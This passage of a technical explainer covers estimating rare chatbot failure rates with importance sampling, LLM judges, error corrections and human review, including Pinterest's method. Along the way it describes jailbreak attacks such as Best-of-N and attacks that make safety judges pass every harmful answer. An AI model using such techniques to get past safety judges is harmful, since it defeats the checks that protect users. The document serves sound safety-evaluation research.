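These proposals make stories with scores above 5 common, but not necessarily the newly included stories, which score between 3 and 5. Liu and colleagues make the argument for an ideal proposal, which would produce only stories above 5. A real altered copy that mixes in the target's probabilities can still produce the newly included stories, so its estimate remains unbiased in theory. But if it produces them too rarely, most tests give a low estimate, as in the bell-curve example with a missed region.

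In weighted ensemble sampling, the target model generates every token, and the weights preserve the original probabilities on average. The total weight of any set of answers is therefore an unbiased estimate of that set's probability, even if the evaluator defines the set after sampling. The evaluator only has to judge the stored answers again.

Small differences between versions mean little because the reference is itself uncertain. It rests on about 46 stories at the highest cut-off and 303 at the lowest, so its own relative error is about 15% and 6% respectively. A version's measured error of 1% is therefore partly luck, but chance variation in the reference is too small to explain an error of 60%.

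Lowering a cut-off is also a small change, because the new failures resemble the old ones. If the developer switched from toxicity to dangerous medical advice, the weighted ensemble would still be unbiased, but its groups might not separate answers by the new risk. The ensemble could then be less precise than plain sampling.

Fitted proposals handle a narrower definition more easily, since they already cover every failure that remains. An evaluator who expects the definition to change can fit the proposal to the widest plausible one and later count only the failures that meet a narrower one. But the milder failures would then take up most of the samples. In the rhinoceros example, only 15% of the failures at a cut-off of 3 also reach 5.

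### When the judge changes its verdict

A language model that samples its verdicts may flag an answer once and clear it the next time. Let J(x, y) be the probability that the judge flags answer y to question x. With one verdict per answer, importance sampling is unbiased for the judge's mean verdict:

Σ M(y | x) · J(x, y), with the sum running over all answers y.

The importance weight corrects for how the evaluator drew the answer, and the verdict is an unbiased estimate of J. The evaluator can ask for several verdicts and use the share that are "yes" in place of the single 0 or 1. This reduces the variance without changing what the test estimates.

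The failure rate also depends on how the evaluator combines repeated verdicts on the same answer. Suppose the judge always flags 1 in 100,000 answers. Another 1 in 1,000 are borderline, and it flags each of these 10% of the time. Averaging the verdicts gives a failure rate of 11 in 100,000. If the evaluator asks many times and goes by the majority, the borderline answers no longer count as failures and the rate is 1 in 100,000. If the evaluator asks a second time only about flagged answers and counts those flagged both times, the rate is about 2 in 100,000.

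Random errors in ratings are a bigger problem for splitting because it uses the ratings to choose which samples to keep. In the bell-curve example, where a failure is a true value above 4, suppose each rating adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single rating then exceeds 4 with probability 1.73 × 10⁻⁴, which is 5.5 times the true failure rate. Splitting on these ratings estimates that higher probability, and only about 12% of its final samples are real failures, while the rest have true values below 4 that random error raised above it.

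Samples rated too high by chance also tend to stay unchanged. Suppose the level is 4 and a sample with a true value of 3 gets a rating of 4.2. When the evaluator changes the sample slightly, the new version gets a new rating, which exceeds 4 only about 2% of the time. The evaluator therefore undoes nearly every change and keeps the original.

Importance sampling with one rating per answer would also give an estimate of 1.73 × 10⁻⁴. But if the ratings didn't affect which answers the evaluator drew, rating the same answers again and averaging brings the estimate closer to the true rate. After splitting, however, even perfect new ratings of the final samples would give an estimate about a third too low, because they can't restore real failures that an unlucky rating had excluded. Averaging four ratings at every splitting step reduces the overestimate from a factor of 5.5 to 1.6, but requires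 four times as many ratings.

Running the judge at temperature 0 makes its ratings repeatable but not necessarily correct, so the search may still select wordings that happen to get a high rating. Randomness in the target's answers can also make the search keep prompts that scored high by chance, even when the score is exact. For example, a prompt that once produces an unusually long answer can stay in the search for several levels even if its next answer would be short. Greedy decoding prevents this, but the test then covers only one of the many answers the model could give to each prompt.

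## What the judge's errors do to the estimate

Even a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be wrong. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If p is the true failure probability, then

flagged rate = sensitivity · p + false-positive rate · (1 − p)

Suppose one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, and the judge flags 90% of dangerous answers and one in 1,000 harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags an average of 0.9 dangerous ones and 100 harmless ones. The evaluator would report a failure rate about 100 times the true rate, and about 99% of the flagged answers would be harmless.

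Missed failures distort the estimate much less than false positives do. A judge that misses half of all failures halves their contribution to the estimate, but false positives can exceed the true rate by any factor. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one item in 1,000 breaks the rules. A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 nearly doubles the measured rate in that example, while catching 50% of violations instead of 90% lowers it by only 40% of the true rate.

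False positives also build up over repeated answers. In the earlier example, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 flags 63% of safe requests after 10,000 answers to each. At one in 50,000, it would still flag 18%, the same share of requests on which Angell and colleagues counted a failure by Olmo-3-7B.

That match doesn't show that the Olmo failures were false alarms. The same test also gives some evidence that the judge rarely flags harmless answers, because for 82% of requests it flagged none of the 10,000 answers. A judge that flagged one in 1,000 harmless answers at random would have flagged at least one answer to practically every request. The judge evidently classifies plain refusals correctly, but its accuracy on less clear answers could be much lower.

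### Correcting the flagged rate

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for screening tests, which solves the formula above for p:

p = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this method for language-model judges. People label a set of answers, the evaluator measures the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on that set, and the confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those rates. The method works well for common outcomes. With a sensitivity of 90%, a false-positive rate of 30% and a flagged rate of 30%, about 200 labelled answers give a 95% interval 0.1 wide.

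When failures are rare, the correction subtracts the false-positive rate from a flagged rate that is almost the same. In the example, the two rates are 0.001 and 0.001009. To estimate p to within 10%, the evaluator has to know the false-positive rate to within about one in a million, which takes roughly a billion labelled harmless answers. People could get the same precision without a judge by labelling 10 million random answers.

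With 10,000 labelled harmless answers, the evaluator expects ten false positives. There is a 42% chance of getting 11 or more, which makes the corrected estimate negative, and a 46% chance of getting nine or fewer, which makes it at least 12 times too high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a classifier of similar review comments, replaces negative estimates with zero. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for cases of pregnancy in police reports of road crashes, warns that at a true rate near one in 1,000 the corrected count "becomes meaningless" unless the classifier makes almost no false positives.

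*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the labelled answers differently. It starts with the failure rate among them and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts on a much larger set:

p̂ = labelled failure rate + λ · (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the labelled set)

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the judge, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. The basic version, which sets λ to 1, would need about a billion labels in the example, according to the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The best λ is about 0.009, which gives the judge almost no weight and reduces the 10 million human labels needed by less than 1%.

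A better formula wouldn't help much. Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI with the best λ is as precise as any such method can be in large samples, if the labelled answers are chosen at random. An evaluator who wants to label fewer answers therefore has to choose them non-randomly.

### Comparing two models with one correction

Developers often want to know whether a new model fails less often than the old one. A judge's error rates can differ between the two models, so measuring them once and using them for both can give the wrong answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The paper summarises a judge's quality as its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on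 the other's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that favoured the wrong model.

Fiedler recommends checking this quality score before trusting a corrected estimate. For rare failures, a high score isn't enough. The judge in the example scores 0.899, even though 99% of its flags are wrong. Suppose its false-positive rate is 0.10% for the old chatbot and 0.11% for a new version with a different tone. If both chatbots give dangerous answers equally often, applying the same correction to both still makes the new one's estimated failure rate higher than the old one's by 11 times the true rate.

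### False positives with large weights

Importance sampling makes real failures common in the sample, but if a judge decides which answers are failures, the method still estimates the rate at which the judge flags answers. In the earlier thyroid example, the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries, and the altered copy does so once in ten. The table shows how the judge would label 1,000 answers from the copy.

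| Answer | Number | Flagged | Weight of each | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 | 0.0001 | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| Harmless | 900 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 100 in 100,000 |

Real failures make up 99% of the flagged answers, but false positives carry 99% of the weight, because the chatbot writes harmless answers slightly more often than the copy does. In about 41% of tests, the judge makes no false positives and the estimate is close to the truth. In the rest, even one false positive makes the estimate at least 110 times too high. An evaluator who reports only that 99% of the flagged answers were real failures would hide this error.

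Here the weights would reveal the problem, because one answer carries 99% of the total. But fitting the proposal automatically can hide it. The loss that Angell and colleagues use to choose their settings multiplies each flagged answer by its weight, so one false positive would count as much as 11,000 real failures. The fit would then favour settings that reproduce the judge's mistakes. The ideal proposal for this flagged rate would produce false positives 99% of the time, all with the same small weight, so the estimate would look very stable.

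Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples, but the same judge scored both. Agreement between the two supports the weights and the choice of proposal, but it isn't evidence that the flagged answers are harmful. If the judge is wrong, both methods would converge on the same wrong rate. The judge for the harmful requests was a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small model, and Angell and colleagues note as a limitation that it can make mistakes.

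### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

Among randomly drawn answers in the example, false positives outnumber correctly flagged failures by 111 to 1. For half of a search's finds to be real, the search has to increase the ratio of real failures to false positives 111-fold. Selecting answers by the judge's verdict does not favour real failures over false positives.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the effect with human labels. Its researchers attacked four open-weight models with 100 harmful requests and five methods. They sent an answer to human labellers only if the StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues also used, had given it a harm score above 0.5. Of 6,642 such answers, people rated 1,437 as harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its description of the ratings fits these counts.)

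The researchers then gave four other judges a selection of answers, half harmful and half harmless. The judges' average accuracy was slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. For unaltered requests to Llama-3.1-8B, one judge was right 45% of the time. Changing the cut-off didn't help, because the judges' scores hardly separated harmful from harmless answers.

The test included only answers that the first judge had flagged. That excluded all the obvious refusals and left mostly hard cases, so these figures don't show how the judges perform on ordinary output. They also don't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. But a failure estimate is built from flagged answers, and most of the flagged answers here were harmless.

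The Best-of-N attack makes small random changes to a request, samples up to 10,000 answers, and keeps the one a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison of attacks, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. To make the correction, they multiplied the success rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. This is rough, because a request with ten flagged answers is more likely to include a real failure than a request with one. Across several attacks, human raters did not consistently find the answers more harmful after further optimisation.

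Adding more judges gives little protection against errors because the judges make similar mistakes. Three of the judges were right on only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong, compared with 51% to 59% of answers overall. For some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

Judges can also miss real failures when the output is unusual. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of a model's answers raised the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Attacks aimed at the judge made some judges pass every harmful answer. If the misses were random, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 66% would lower the estimate by about a quarter. But if the judge misses every failure written in a certain style, the estimate leaves those failures out entirely, and the judge's scores won't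 guide a search toward more of them.

### Choosing which answers people label

Reviewing the answers the judge has flagged usually requires the fewest human labels. The table compares the number of labels needed for a relative error of 10% in the running example, assuming unlimited use of the judge.

| Answers that people label | Labels needed | Covers failures the judge missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random harmless answers, for the Rogan–Gladen correction | 1 billion | Yes, if the sensitivity is known |
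| Random answers, for PPI with λ = 1 | 1 billion | Yes |
| Random answers, for PPI with the best λ | 9.9 million | Yes |
| Random answers, without a judge | 10 million | Yes |
| All flagged answers from plain sampling | 11,200 | No |
| All answers from the altered copy | 900 | Yes |
| All flagged answers from the altered copy | 90 | No |

Reviewing flagged answers works so well because it removes the false positives one by one, without the evaluator needing to know the false-positive rate. With importance sampling, the evaluator keeps each answer's weight and replaces the judge's verdict with the human reviewer's. In the thyroid example, people would review about 91 answers. The corrected estimate would be 0.9 in 100,000, which is a tenth too low because the judge missed a tenth of the failures.

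To include those, people also have to label some unflagged answers. If each unflagged answer has a chance c of review, every failure found among them counts 1/c times:

p̂ = (1/n) · [Σ wᵢFᵢ over flagged answers + Σ wᵢFᵢ/c over reviewed unflagged answers]

Here Fᵢ is the human verdict. Of the 1,000 answers from the altered copy, about 909 are unflagged, and ten of those are dangerous. If people review all the flagged answers and a random 200 of the unflagged ones, they label 291 answers and get a relative error of about 11%. Labelling all 1,000 would reduce it only to 9.5%. Unflagged answers with unusually large weights should have a higher chance of review, because a missed failure among them could outweigh all the others.

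Under plain sampling, this second step is nearly hopeless because only one unflagged answer in a million is a missed failure. If people label 3,000 unflagged answers and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the rate of missed failures, which is 100 times the true failure rate.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with much more common problems. The researchers used an automatic scanner to look for flaws in records of AI agents at work, and aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records per benchmark. They struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed flaws, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide confidence intervals.

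*Counting the Uncounted* uses the Rogan–Gladen correction only on reports that a first screening picked out. Human readers found that about 78% of these were real cases, so the correction no longer subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The researchers estimate the cases among the remaining reports separately, and people read every one of those reports that the model marks as positive or borderline.

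### Errors by human reviewers

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and their mistakes distort the estimate more when real failures are rare. Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 2% of harmless answers as failures. Of the 11,200 flagged answers from plain sampling, about 11,100 are harmless, so the reviewer confirms 222 of them along with the 100 real failures. The estimate is then about three times the true value. A second and third reviewer need to check only the 322 confirmed answers, but this helps less if all three reviewers misjudge the same answers.

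Reviewers who see almost only harmless answers also start to miss the dangerous ones, a tendency called the *prevalence effect*. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied it on a platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of abnormal cells at 20% but changed how often abnormal cells appeared among the practice cases with known answers. A balanced mix of practice cases reduced misses, as did asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. An evaluator could similarly mix known dangerous answers into the unflagged ones that people review, as long as the planted answers are left out of the estimate.

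### Measuring harmful content on Pinterest

Social media companies have a similar measurement problem. Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a particular rule. The company knows how many views each item received, so it has the exact reference distribution that chatbot evaluators usually lack.

Each day, the system:

1. draws items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model,
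2. has a language model label each item according to the written policy,
3. weights the labels to undo the effect of the risk score on the sample.

This is importance sampling, so a worse risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Over a year of daily use, this sampling produced 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Relying too heavily on the score also reduces precision. In a simulation in which 0.48% of views went to violations, raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample from 1.9% to 20%, but made the confidence interval 2.9 times wider because a few items had very large weights.

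Dobi and colleagues worry more about the judge's false positives than about its misses, so they write its instructions to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level. They normally report the uncorrected rate, but apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias is almost as large as the changes they want to detect.

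In their simulation, that would mean correcting the estimate once the false-positive rate passes about 0.05%. If all items had equal weights, it would take about 2,700 labelled harmless items to measure such a rate precisely enough to keep the error in the result to 10%. The correction is practical when the violation rate is 0.5%, but it would need about a billion labels in the example of one dangerous answer in 100,000.

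The labelled items must also come from the same kind of sample as the estimate. Suppose 1% of items receive half of all views, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless items in this group but only 0.1% of the others. An ordinary random sample of items would give a false-positive rate of 0.11%, but the rate that affects the estimate is 0.55%. Pinterest therefore sends a random part of each daily sample to human reviewers and applies the same weights to their labels.

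Because false positives push the measured rate up, Dobi and colleagues are suspicious of sudden increases. They relabel the items and send the ones that most affect the estimate to policy experts. Someone evaluating a chatbot could do the same with the few flagged answers that account for most of the estimated failure rate.

Pinterest also compared human reviewers' decisions with its experts' judgments. In two policy areas, a majority vote of three reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, so the single reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least that share of the harmless test items. A majority vote of three language models had a false-positive rate 2.7 points lower than the single reviewer's in one area and 0.6 points higher in the other. The test items may have been harder than ordinary content, but an error rate near 1% is far too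 high to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 without further checks.

### When people disagree about what counts

Every method so far treats a human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that either people agree or a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked 90 labelling assignments and found 95% agreement on whether answers were harmful. That is high for this kind of work, but the remaining 5% is 5,000 times a failure rate of one in 100,000. People would disagree much less about ordinary answers than about these flagged ones, but even if they disputed only one answer in 10,000, the disputed answers would outnumber the clear failures.

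In *Counting the Uncounted*, two readers had an agreement score of 0.944, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But this score covers only the 212 of 229 reports that both readers classified definitely, and the study left 15 uncertain reports out of its rates. Leaving out uncertain cases does little harm when clear ones are common, but when a failure is rare, the uncertain cases may be the majority.

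Some disagreements come from how failure is defined. The StrongREJECT judge's instructions reward specific and correct information that would help a malicious user. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A confident but useless recipe for a weapon is therefore a failure under the second definition but may not be under the first. Angell and colleagues print an answer that reasonable people could classify either way. It offers general information on how people produce fake passports, warns that this is illegal, and then begins a list of steps. It scored exactly 0.75, just enough to count as harmful.

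Experts at Pinterest find that most of the judge's false positives are items that come close to violating the policy. When widely viewed items keep appearing among the flagged ones, the experts decide whether each reflects a mistake by the judge, a new kind of threat or a gap in the policy. If the policy is unclear, they rewrite it. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, ambiguous cases and changes in topic cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does, and that larger samples alone don't fix this.

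An evaluator can report how much the estimate depends on such disagreements. Suppose five pharmacists review the 91 flagged answers to the thyroid question. All five call 60 of them dangerous, at least three call 75 dangerous, and at least one calls 90 dangerous. With the weights from the altered copy, the estimated failure rates are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 in 100,000. Drawing more answers would make each estimate more precise, but the three would still differ.

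The range can also be much wider. Suppose the remaining flagged answer advises the patient to take a missed tablet together with the next one, and one pharmacist considers this dangerous. The chatbot gives this advice often, so the answer has a weight of about 1.1. Counting it as a failure raises the highest of the three rates from 0.9 to about 112 in 100,000 and leaves the other two unchanged. The developer has to decide whether the advice is a failure, because no sampling method can determine that.
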